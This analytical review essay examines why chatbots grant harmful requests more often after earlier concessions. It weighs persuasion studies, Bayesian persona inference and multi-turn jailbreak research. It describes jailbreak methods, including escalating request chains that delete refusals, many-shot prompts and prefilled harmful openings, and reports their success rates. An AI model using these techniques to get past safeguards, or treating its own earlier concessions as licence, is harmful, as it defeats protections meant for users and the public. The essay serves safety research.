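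The insult experiment shows how an earlier exchange could raise compliance without any pull towards consistency. In the example refusal that Meincke and colleagues give, GPT-4o mini responds to the bare request as if the user were feeling low, and offers to listen. That is a sensible response to a request for an insult with no context. If the user has already asked for and received a milder insult, the next request looks much more like part of a game. The model may therefore have complied because the earlier exchange made the user's intent clearer. Supplied content is an unlikely explanation, because the milder insult contains nothing the model needs to write the next one.

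The 2025 drug experiment has a different problem. GPT-4o mini had no reason to refuse to explain the harmless substance, so its answer was hardly a concession, yet giving it raised compliance with the target request from almost zero to 100%. This is poor evidence that models become more willing to do wrong once they have done a little wrong. The earlier answer may simply have made the target request look like another ordinary chemistry question, or given the model a pattern to follow. The result is still compatible with the human comparison, since nobody refused the small favour in Pliner's cancer-campaign study either.

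Agreeing to a harmless request first does not always raise later compliance, even with the same model. The neutral factual question that Jordan used as a control lowered compliance most on the version of GPT-5 mini that Meincke and colleagues had tested, from 46.0% to 11.5%, a fall of 34.5 points. Meincke and colleagues had found a rise of 33 points after an earlier answer, but the two studies used different target requests and judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

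The effect may depend on how similar the requests are. In the commitment treatment, the model has already answered a question of the same kind as the target, while Jordan's factual question calls for a different kind of answer from the opinion that follows. This is consistent with the human account, because residents who had displayed a small sign were especially willing to display a large one on the same subject. It is also consistent with an account in which the model continues giving the kind of answer it has been giving.

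### When the user supplies the related text

The reciprocity test in the 2026 study offers a rough way to separate the model's agreement from the material that comes with it. The user provides instructions for an easier, related substance and then makes the target request. In the published examples, the model explains that same easier substance in the commitment treatment. Both versions of the reciprocity conversation contain the instructions and differ only in whether the user claims to have photographed them or copied them out by hand.

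The models complied 24% of the time in the first version and 31% in the second, compared with 83% after they had supposedly given the related instructions themselves. If the topic and the supplied content explained the compliance, the instructions should have raised it wherever they came from. The gap of more than 50 points therefore seems to be evidence that the model's own agreement matters.

This evidence is weak, though, because the wording around the instructions also differs. The direct request alone got 47% compliance, about twice the rate for the same request with photographed instructions attached. Either the related text or something else in the message lowered compliance. A user who offers chemistry notes and then asks for help with a regulated substance may look manipulative, and these models sometimes comply less when they detect manipulation. Whatever the cause, we can't tell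 from the low rates how much the text would have helped if the user had presented it more naturally.

Wording matters in the other controls too. They are all supposed to be free of persuasion, and they ask the same three models about the same six substances, yet compliance ranges from 19% in the control for liking to 57% in the control for social proof. This 38-point difference is slightly larger than the commitment effect. The control for social proof includes the claim that university courses commonly discuss the procedure, which probably makes the request look more innocent even without added persuasion.

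The two sets of instructions may also have differed. The published examples show only placeholders for them, and a long, detailed answer from the model could be more useful than a short note from the user. The 2025 study doesn't resolve this, because in its reciprocity test the user answered a philosophical question unrelated to insults or drugs. A proper comparison would put identical instructions in the user's message in one conversation and in an assistant turn in the other, and change as little else as possible.

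In the control for liking, the user mentions that the model has discussed such procedures before. This comes close to the pattern that Meincke and colleagues expected models to have learned from human dialogue, in which someone recalls past support and then asks for more. Yet this control had the lowest compliance in the study, while the commitment treatment, which contains no such reminder, had the highest compliance and produced the biggest effect. The rest of the wording also differs, so this doesn't prove that reminders are useless.

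Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. In 2025, they had also adjusted the prompts for each principle to avoid requests that the model would always grant or always refuse. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* gives an example of a small change with a large effect. For one substance, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when the user's sister did. That 60-point rise is far above the average for commitment, and it involved no earlier reply.

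### How closely the models resemble people

The size of the effects is also a problem for the comparison. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the effects in their 2025 study were about ten times as large as those typical of social science. People who have done a small favour are usually only somewhat more likely to do a large one. GPT-4o mini almost never explained how to make the drug when asked directly, but did so in all 1,000 conversations that began with a question about the harmless substance. If the model had merely absorbed the habit from human writing, one might expect it to be about as strong as it is in people.

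Extreme results from a single model are less strange than they look, because running one model 1,000 times is more like asking the same person a question 1,000 times than like asking 1,000 different people. A modest average in a human study may come from a few people whose answer changes completely and many whose answer doesn't change. The extreme results are also less informative than they look, since the 2026 study covers three models and six substances, with one pair of prompts for each principle. The 500 repetitions make the rates precise but don't add to the variety of models, substances or wordings.

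A more direct test of the parahuman account is whether other persuasion techniques that work on people also work on models. Jordan's results with the door-in-the-face technique suggest that this depends on the model. After refusing a large request, Anthropic's Opus 5 granted the smaller one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when Jordan asked for it directly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro granted the smaller request less often after refusing the large one, at 1.7% compared with 24.7% when asked directly. On GPT-5 mini, where commitment had raised compliance by 33 points, the technique had no clear effect.

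Both companies presumably train their models on much the same kind of human writing, so a habit that comes from that writing should appear in both companies' models. Meincke and colleagues could answer that later training with human feedback differs between companies and may strengthen some habits and suppress others. That is plausible, but it makes the account much less useful for prediction, because knowing that a technique works on people would not be enough to tell whether it will work on a new model.

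The account is also closer than it first appears to the simpler explanation that a model's earlier replies are just evidence of how the assistant in this conversation answers. Meincke and colleagues describe a probabilistic mechanism in which social cues make a "yes" more likely to come next. Neither explanation requires the model to have a motive for being consistent. They differ on whether the model has learned something specific to human commitments, such as the difference between a favour done freely and one done for pay. The studies of 2025 and 2026 did not vary the reason for the first reply, so their results can't show whether a model is following through on a commitment or continuing the pattern of its earlier replies.

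## The view that an earlier reply is evidence for the next one

A concession could make further compliance more likely even if a model does not tend to honour commitments. The concession is part of the text that the model continues, and in human writing, what someone has just done is usually a good guide to what they will do next. A model trained to predict that writing should therefore use the earlier reply to predict the next one.

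*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) sets out the usual notation. Call the user's messages u₁, u₂ and so on, and the model's replies a₁, a₂ and so on. The model draws its reply at turn t from

p(aₜ | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

which is the probability of each possible reply given everything that either side has written so far. For a direct request, only the request stands to the right of the bar. After a concession, the smaller request and the model's answer to it stand there too.

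Changing the earlier reply a₁ changes the model's input, so it can change the next reply whether or not the model has anything like a sense of commitment. The notation doesn't specify the size or direction of this change, and there may be none, since a function can ignore part of its input. Predicting a precedent effect requires a further assumption about how models use their earlier replies.

### Inferring what kind of assistant is replying

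The most developed proposal is that a model infers from the conversation what kind of assistant is speaking and replies as that kind of assistant would. It comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without further training. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes this as inference about a hidden concept that the examples share. If every example translates English into French, the model gives more weight to "French translation" and continues translating into French. *PICLe* (2024) extends the idea to personas, which are characters with typical opinions and habits. It treats a model's output as a weighted average of what many personas would write, and the prompt changes the weights.

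Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a fuller account in *The Persona Selection Model*, which they credit to several earlier writers. During the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some grasp of the people in it. Later training makes one character, the Assistant, the default and refines its traits. The model then answers a user as if it were writing the Assistant's next line. A compliant opening to a reply is evidence that the Assistant is complying, so the model continues that way. Marks and colleagues make this point about the opening words of a single reply, but the same reasoning applies to earlier turns. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account explains.

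Bayes' rule shows how such an inference should work. Suppose the assistant in a conversation could be either lenient or strict. The odds that it is lenient are the probability that it is lenient divided by the probability that it is strict. Each reply then changes the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of reply 1 × likelihood ratio of reply 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before any reply. The likelihood ratio of a reply is the probability that a lenient assistant would give it, divided by the probability that a strict one would. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use the same rule to compare one persona with every alternative. They call the result the model's "belief" in the persona, meaning only how much weight that persona has in the model's predictions.

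Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the replies are independent once we know which kind of assistant is speaking. The formula also leaves out the user's messages, although a borderline request can itself be evidence about the kind of assistant, because some kinds receive such requests more often than others.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the formula implies.

| | Lenient assistant | Strict assistant |
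|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of granting a borderline request | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of granting a harmful request | 0.6 | 0.01 |

If the user makes the harmful request directly, the model complies with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 6.9%. If the model has first granted a borderline request, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, which raises the odds of a lenient assistant from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47.1%. The probability of complying with the harmful request is then 0.471 × 0.6 + 0.529 × 0.01, or 28.8%. Refusing the borderline request has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, and lowers the odds of a lenient assistant.

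| Earlier replies in the conversation | Probability that the assistant is lenient | Compliance with the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 10% | 6.9% |
| One concession | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Two concessions | 87.7% | 52.7% |
| One refusal | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| One concession and one refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| An answer that both kinds would always give | 10% | 6.9% |

In this example, a single concession quadruples compliance without any drive to be consistent. Further concessions soon add little, because compliance can't go above the lenient assistant's 60%. A concession also has much less effect if the prior probability that the assistant is lenient is very low. If it is 0.1% instead of 10%, a concession raises compliance only from 1.1% to 1.5%. The effect should therefore be largest for borderline requests, like those Meincke and colleagues chose, and small for requests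 that a model almost always refuses.

The last row of the table is where this account differs most from the human findings. A reply that any assistant would give has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't change compliance. Almost nobody refused the sticker in Pliner's study or the petition in Schwarzwald's, yet both favours raised later donations. (Jordan's neutral factual question, which lowered compliance on all nine models, doesn't fit the last row either.)

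A concession is also weak evidence when the developer's instructions require it, since a strict assistant would follow them too. If such instructions led the lenient assistant to grant the borderline request with probability 0.95 and the strict one with probability 0.9, the concession would raise the probability of harmful compliance only from 6.9% to 7.2%. Marks and colleagues describe a similar pattern in training. Models that learned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

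Self-perception theory makes the same prediction about paid favours, because it also treats past behaviour as evidence of character. Comparing required concessions with voluntary ones therefore can't show which of the two accounts is right.

### Selection on granted replies

The jump from 6.9% to 28.8% suggests that a user gains by asking for something borderline first. In this example, the user gains nothing on average. Suppose 1,000 users make the borderline request and then the harmful one. The model grants the borderline request to 170 of them, since 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and about 49 of those users then get the harmful reply. It refuses the other 830, of whom about 20 get the harmful reply anyway. The total is 69 in 1,000, the same as for the direct request:

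0.17 × 28.8% + 0.83 × 2.4% = 6.9%

Before the first reply arrives, the possible increase in belief exactly balances the possible decrease, each weighted by its probability. This is a general property of Bayesian inference, and it holds for any number of borderline requests, provided that the model writes its own replies and all of them stay in the conversation.

The average rises only if someone discards the refusals. A researcher who keeps only the 170 conversations with a concession will report 28.8% compliance, which makes the first request look very effective next to the 6.9% for the direct request. Wang and colleagues' automated method also discards refusals. It removes refused turns and tries again, so it can get a concession in nearly every conversation, when only 17% would otherwise contain one.

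These two kinds of selection can have different effects, depending on why some conversations are more lenient than others. The leniency may be fixed before the conversation starts, perhaps because the service sends some users to a more permissive model. A concession then only shows which model the user has. Dropping the refused conversations still gives 28.8%, because a larger share of those that remain are with the permissive model. But if a user with the strict model keeps trying until it grants the borderline request, the model is still strict, so average compliance with the harmful request stays at 6.9%.

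The other possibility is the persona account, in which a single model infers its own leniency from the transcript. On this account, retrying until the model grants the borderline request raises compliance to 28.8% across all conversations, because the transcript no longer contains refusals. Writing a concession into all 1,000 conversations should also produce 28.8% compliance, compared with 6.9% if leniency is fixed in advance. A high success rate among conversations where the model granted the borderline request fits either possibility, so it can't show a precedent effect.

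The balance of gains and losses also limits how much the persona account can explain. Suppose a model, left to itself, would grant the smaller request with probability q. Under this account, q times the rate of compliance with the target request after a concession can't exceed the rate when the target request is made directly, because conversations in which the model refuses the smaller request can only add to the total. In Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study, compliance was 83% after a concession and 47% when the request was made directly. Inference from the model's reply could therefore explain the whole rise only if the models would have granted the smaller request at most 57% of the time on average.

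The models may well have granted it more often than that. In the 2025 drug experiment, where the figures were 100% and 0.7%, the limit is absurd, because GPT-4o mini would have had to refuse to explain the harmless substance in more than 99% of conversations. Evidence about leniency can't have produced that result. The user's first question, the change of topic or the form of the first answer must have caused most of the difference. A broader version of the account could include these, since a model might infer that it is in a chemistry lesson as well as that the assistant is lenient. But then the user's words can matter as much as the model's.

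### Tests with many earlier replies

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They gave it up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered yes/no questions about itself in keeping with one of five personas, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. They measured the probability that its next answer would fit the same persona. The probability rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, as Bayes' rule implies when the prior is low.

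Each further example added less evidence than the formula above predicts. The total evidence from N examples grew as N raised to a power below 1. If the power were one half, four concessions would count only twice as much as one. With this adjustment, the predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data.

That impressive figure comes from a fairly easy test. In the same experiments, Bigelow and colleagues pushed the model towards or away from each persona by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, which in their theory changes the prior. The held-out data used the same personas with pushes of a different strength. The earlier answers were also planted, and all fitted one persona. The experiments show that a long run of consistent replies influences the next one in an orderly way, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of one concession in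 an ordinary chat.

Anthropic researchers had already found something similar with harmful requests. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, placed invented exchanges, in which an assistant grants harmful requests, before a further harmful request. On Claude 2.0, five exchanges had no visible effect on requests for several kinds of harmful content, while 256 worked consistently. The effect followed a power law:

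average of −log p(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of exchanges, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. The left side measures how unlikely the harmful reply is. If K is zero, doubling n always reduces this value by the same proportion, and a larger α makes it fall faster. The same kind of curve described Claude 2.0's improvement on ordinary tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that the harmful effect is a case of in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples.

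Example exchanges about one kind of harm did not raise compliance with requests about another kind, but examples covering a wide variety of harms did. This is expected under the persona account, because an assistant that grants many unrelated harmful requests is probably lenient in general. An escalating sequence usually stays on one subject, so its concessions should be better evidence of how the assistant will respond on that subject than of its general character.

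Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result from Wolf and colleagues (2023) that follows the same logic. If a model performs Bayesian inference over its input, some prompt, if long enough, can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. In the formula, enough likelihood ratios above 1 outweigh any prior except zero.

Standard safety training made the model less likely to comply with a harmful request presented without examples, but it did not reduce α, so the model still complied when given enough examples. This remained true when the researchers trained the model specifically to respond harmlessly to prompts containing many such examples. In Bayesian terms, the training lowered the prior probability that the assistant is harmful but left the evidence just as strong. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the work, says that fine-tuning merely delayed the effect.

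Changing the prompt worked better. Surrounding 205 harmful exchanges with warnings cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while placing example refusals before them cut it only to 54%. If the refusals were greatly outnumbered, Bayes' rule would explain their small effect. The warnings' effect is harder to explain by counting replies, because the replies didn't change.

### Is the inference really Bayesian?

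A model's replies can follow a Bayesian curve even if the model does not infer a persona internally. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines internal activity directly. As a model read more first-person statements from one of three personas, its internal state moved towards a direction associated with that persona. By the end, the correct persona had an average weight of 0.96, where 1 is a complete match. But nobody knows what prior a model has over personas after training, so the experiment could not check whether the state moved as far as Bayes' rule requires.

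*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Marks and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar reading, which it calls speculative. A model that starts out predicting the Assistant gives low probability to text written in another role, but the probability rises as the text goes on, as if the model's belief were shifting from the Assistant to the role. The paper also cites Lu and colleagues (2025), who found an internal direction that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. Emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant end of this direction and made their behaviour less Assistant-like. Those conversations contained both the user's messages and the model's replies, so we can't tell from them whether the model's own replies caused the drift.

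Some researchers argue that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) reviews work on both sides and describes a finding that replacing the correct labels in examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy. The examples apparently helped mostly by showing which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and what form an answer should take. If a concession works the same way, the model may learn from it that requests of this kind get a full answer with headings and steps, but learn little about the assistant's character.

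The precedent effect, in which a concession raises later compliance, would occur whether a model copies the form of its last reply or infers a lenient persona from it. The two mechanisms would have different effects if the concession had an unusual form. For example, a short, grudging concession would still be evidence of leniency but a poor template for a long, detailed answer.

### Errors that lead to more errors

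The clearest evidence that models condition on their own output comes from their mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. When the first word was wrong, the explanation contained false claims to support it. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime, then supported this with the false claim that it equals 13 × 745.

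Zhang and colleagues then showed each model its own false claims in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers attribute these avoidable errors to models learning to write text consistent with what comes before. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering greatly improved their accuracy. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning usually contained a claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

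This can be explained more simply than by self-consistency pressure. In ordinary writing, a justification matches the answer it supports, so almost any text that begins "No, 9677 is not prime" goes on to give factors. The later claim is also part of the same reply and is meant to support the first. A concession and the next request are less closely connected. In the birthday example, agreeing to write a joke doesn't logically require the chatbot to write the speech.

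Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how errors follow one another in longer answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made fewer errors. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the ratios imply rates of about 50% for the larger model and 80% for the smallest.

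Some topics are harder than others, which could make errors cluster even if no error caused the next. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. But difficulty can also vary within an answer. An answer about a little-known politician may contain errors throughout the paragraph on her childhood but be right about her elections.

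*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by changing the model's earlier replies. The researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the user named a word and the model added its number to a running total. The researchers planted earlier answers with a chosen share of mistakes and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, so a wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

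Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Length alone also reduced many models' accuracy. The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but they still got worse when those answers contained errors. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, and earlier mistakes would presumably not make them worse at adding two numbers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors, much as in the persona account.

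This experiment has the design needed to test the precedent effect, but it only covers arithmetic. Models are specially trained to resist harmful requests, but not to resist the influence of their earlier arithmetic mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks, such as shopping online and finding information, and estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect. They acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of judgement.

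Ordinary conversations contain similar errors. Huang and colleagues used a judge to look for earlier replies that had misled GPT-5.2, and the judge flagged 14.3% of turns. They tested the three most common kinds of error, and none recurred when they replaced the model's earlier replies with filler text of the same length. Some of these errors would probably have disappeared anyway when the model wrote a new reply, so this result somewhat overstates the influence of the earlier replies.

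Earlier replies can mislead a model even when it is not continuing its own work. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a separate language model, the analyser, reads a conversation and extracts what the user wants. When the analyser could see the assistant's replies, the final answers on two of three tasks were less accurate than with no analyser. Telling it to ignore the replies did not solve the problem. Commitment is an unlikely explanation, because the analyser had not committed to anything.

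### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues found that some models did not have this weakness. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. These models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to give a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation, or the model may work out each turn from scratch because its reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the conversation. The model's visible reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers, which fits the second reason.

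Asking models without this training to write out their steps did not stop them from making more mistakes after planted errors. When the researchers deleted the written steps from earlier turns, those models stopped writing steps at all, which is another case of a model copying the form of its earlier replies. Asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, partly because the checking introduced new mistakes.

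Reasoning before answering may not make a model immune to precedent. The three models in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study all reason before answering, and compliance still rose by 36 points after an easier exchange, though the model's reply may not have been the cause. Refusal also differs from arithmetic, where a model trained on correct answers learns to disregard past mistakes because the correct sum is the same whatever it said earlier. Whether to grant a request often depends on the conversation, and a model that ignored the conversation would be a worse assistant.

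### The opening words of a reply

Safety training can make the start of a reply especially important. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training. Given a harmful request and a harmful answer to it, the two versions' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens of the answer but much less after that. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and much of its safety seemed to depend on those words.

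Models without safety training gave far fewer harmful replies when the researchers started the reply for them with a refusal. The most effective opening cut the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma-7B. When the researchers instead supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate in safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

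Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies rarely start to help with something harmful and then refuse halfway through. During reinforcement learning, a model that always begins with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

These results are strong evidence that a few words of compliance can lead to more within one reply, but weaker evidence about the effect of earlier turns. The model starts a new reply each turn, and this kind of safety training has the most effect on how a reply starts. A chatbot that has written the sharper joke can still begin its answer about the speech with a refusal.

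Later work supports this distinction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models partway through a harmful reply. Inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant turn brought out a clear internal signal that the text was harmful, and the signal became clearer the further the reply had gone. The models could therefore still detect harm in the text despite the harmful words already in the reply. Every ordinary reply begins with this marker, so the signal may also be available after a concession, although a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply.

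Training can also reduce the importance of the opening. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which a model learns from its examples. In total over a reply, this suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard training, and the suppression continued well after the opening words.

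### Why prediction alone does not imply a precedent effect

The formula p(reply | all earlier turns) describes any chat model, including one whose earlier concessions don't affect its later replies. In the worked example, developers might train the model to grant harmful requests 1% of the time, whatever it had granted before. It would still generate each token from the whole conversation, but the concession would not change the chance of later harmful compliance. If they trained it to become more cautious after granting something borderline, the concession would lower that chance.

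Even a model trained only to predict human writing won't necessarily become more compliant after a concession. People in stories and forum threads sometimes keep giving way, but they also sometimes lend money twice and refuse the third time. The best prediction depends on the kind of text, and after a series of increasingly unpleasant requests, a careful writer might have the other person lose patience.

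Experiments confirm that later training can change how much earlier replies matter. When Anil and colleagues trained a model to answer harmlessly, harmless examples in the prompt eventually stopped making harmless answers more likely, because the model gave them anyway. The same training barely changed the influence of harmful examples. This makes it hard to predict how a new model will respond to a concession, even if we know that its developers trained it to resist harmful requests.

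An earlier exchange can also have opposite effects on different models. In the worked example, a refusal lowers later compliance. In Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment, a refusal lowered later compliance on Gemini 3.1 Pro but raised it on Opus 5, although both models predict each token from everything that came before.

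## The view that framing and repeated tries explain escalation

A user could get the humiliating birthday speech from the chatbot even if its two earlier jokes had no effect on its willingness. The earlier requests look harmless on their own, since people often write jokes about their relatives. By the third request, the user has described a family party where the brother-in-law is expected to be teased, so a harsh speech looks like a continuation of the teasing. The user's messages also supply much of the material for the speech. If the chatbot declines, the user can describe the speech differently or open a new chat. An attempt may eventually succeed, and the user will show friends that conversation rather than the failed ones.

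On this view, escalation works because of the user's framing, the material in the conversation, and the number of attempts, while the model's earlier agreement adds nothing. Its main prediction, which the other two explanations don't share, is that the success rate should stay about the same if a researcher removes the model's replies and keeps every word from the user. Success should also depend heavily on how many attempts the user gets and how well the user chooses them. Most studies of escalating sequences aim to find weaknesses in models rather than explain them, so each rules out only some of the possible causes.

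### An escalating method that rarely fails

Some of the highest published success rates come from Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025). Their *Foot-In-The-Door* describes a different method from the one that Wang and colleagues published under almost the same title a year earlier. They tried it on seven models, with 100 harmful requests from a public collection called JailbreakBench and 80 from another, HarmBench. On average, it succeeded with 94% of the first set and 91% of the second. GPT-4o resisted best, at 88% and 84%. (Weng and colleagues give higher figures for GPT-4o in their text, but only the ones in their table fit the averages.)

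A helper model prepares a series of requests, twelve in the main experiment, that leads from a harmless one to the target. A program then puts them to the tested model one at a time. If the model refuses, the program deletes the refused request from the conversation. It then either tries an intermediate request or asks the model to redo its last reply more fully, and continues as though the refusal had never happened. Each target takes 16 model calls on average, and Weng and colleagues tried each target three times.

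As with Wang and colleagues' method, the transcript before the target request therefore contains only requests that the model granted, and any of the three explanations could account for the high success rate.

Weng and colleagues prefer a psychological explanation, in which each small wrong lowers the model's resistance to the next. They scored the replies for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth. They take this as a sign that the model's safety training weakens during the conversation. But they had designed the requests to become more harmful at each step, so a model that answered all twelve with the same readiness would also have produced increasingly harmful replies.

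Their tests of the method's parts are more informative. When they removed everything the program does after a refusal except deleting the refusal, success fell on every model for which they give figures.

| Model | Full method | Without the responses to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 75% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 95% | 76% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 94% | 80% |

Rewording, intermediate requests and demands for a fuller reply thus account for 14 to 39 percentage points. All three are things the user does, which supports the third explanation, though a fuller reply is also a larger concession and might set a stronger precedent. Without them, the prepared series of requests still succeeded more than half the time, and extra attempts after a refusal can't explain those successes.

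### How much extra tries explain

Repeated attempts can produce a large difference between a conversation and a single request. If attempt *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated method that revised its requests based on the model's replies succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time in one. It attributes the difference to gradual steering and adaptation. Yet if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵) without any steering. The true effect of having five chances is probably smaller, because some requests are harder than others, and repeating a request that the model always refuses doesn't help. Still, the two published rates can't show that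 steering contributed anything.

A method can also make many attempts and still usually fail. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, Chain of Attack, a rival multi-turn method, used 30 model calls per target and succeeded only 28% and 25% of the time on the two collections. Their own method needed about half as many calls. The content of the calls therefore makes a large difference, in addition to any effect of their number.

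*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 multi-turn methods and reports some new experiments, including a direct comparison of repetition with escalation. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a standard label for such reviews in computer security.) Li and colleagues made the harmful request once in the first condition. In the second, they made it up to ten times in the same conversation, with small changes of wording. In the third, they used Weng and colleagues' method with a limit of ten turns.

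| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalating sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

A target counted as a success if any reply within the limit was harmful enough, so the repeated request and the escalating sequence had similar numbers of chances to succeed. Repetition raised the success rate only 2 to 6 points above that of the direct request, while escalation raised it 39 to 62 points. This suggests that a long conversation with a persistent user is not enough to produce the effect.

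The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because asking again after a refusal leaves the refusal in the conversation. By the tenth attempt, the model reads a transcript in which it has refused nine times, whereas Weng and colleagues' method deletes refusals. The gap between the two conditions might come from the escalating requests, the concessions, or the absence of refusals, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

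A better test of repetition would be to try each request in ten new conversations. If GPT-4o had the same 12% chance of granting every request on each attempt, at least one of the ten would succeed 72% of the time, about as often as the escalating sequence. For Llama-3.3-70B the figure would be 40%, compared with 44% for the sequence. These are upper limits, because a model that always granted the same 12% of requests and always refused the rest would still be at 12% after ten attempts. GPT-4o's rate could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 72%, so these data reveal very little about how much repeated tries contribute.

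Researchers can also measure the effect of repeated tries by limiting them. Zhang and colleagues did this in *MT-JailBench*, testing five multi-turn methods on 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each method with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited each method to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts after a failure.

With fewer tries allowed, the success rate of Weng and colleagues' method fell by only 7.5 points on GPT-4o, 5.7 on GPT-5 and 4.4 on Llama-3-8B, and did not change on Llama-3-70B. ActorBreaker, which normally starts over with a new approach when it fails, lost between 20.1 and 35.9 points. The value of extra tries thus depends on the method, and a published rate may mostly measure how long the program was allowed to search. But even the smaller allowance permits many more than one try, so the test shows only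 that Weng and colleagues' method doesn't need a very large allowance.

In two further results from these papers, success grows with the number of separate conversations. Zhang and colleagues ran two methods up to 15 times on each request, stopping once a run succeeded, and both methods succeeded on more requests after the first run. Li and colleagues tried between one and five different approaches to each target, using a related method. For every model they tested, success rose as they added approaches, then began to level off. They suggest that adding approaches mainly raises the chance of finding one that works, rather than changing how any of them works.

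*MultiBreak* (2026) removes repeated tries by counting only one attempt of each kind. Multi-turn conversations still succeeded more often than single requests, and conversations with more turns succeeded more often than those with fewer. This is good evidence that something other than the number of tries matters. It doesn't identify what, because the single requests had the same harmful goals but came from a different automated method, so they differed from the conversations in wording as well as length.

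### How much lenient judges explain

An escalating sequence almost always ends with the model saying something about the subject, which a lenient judge may count as a success. The success rate of Weng and colleagues' method on GPT-4o fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. The table adds the results for other models and for the limit on tries.

| Model | Original settings | Fewer tries | Three judges agree | Both limits |
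|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
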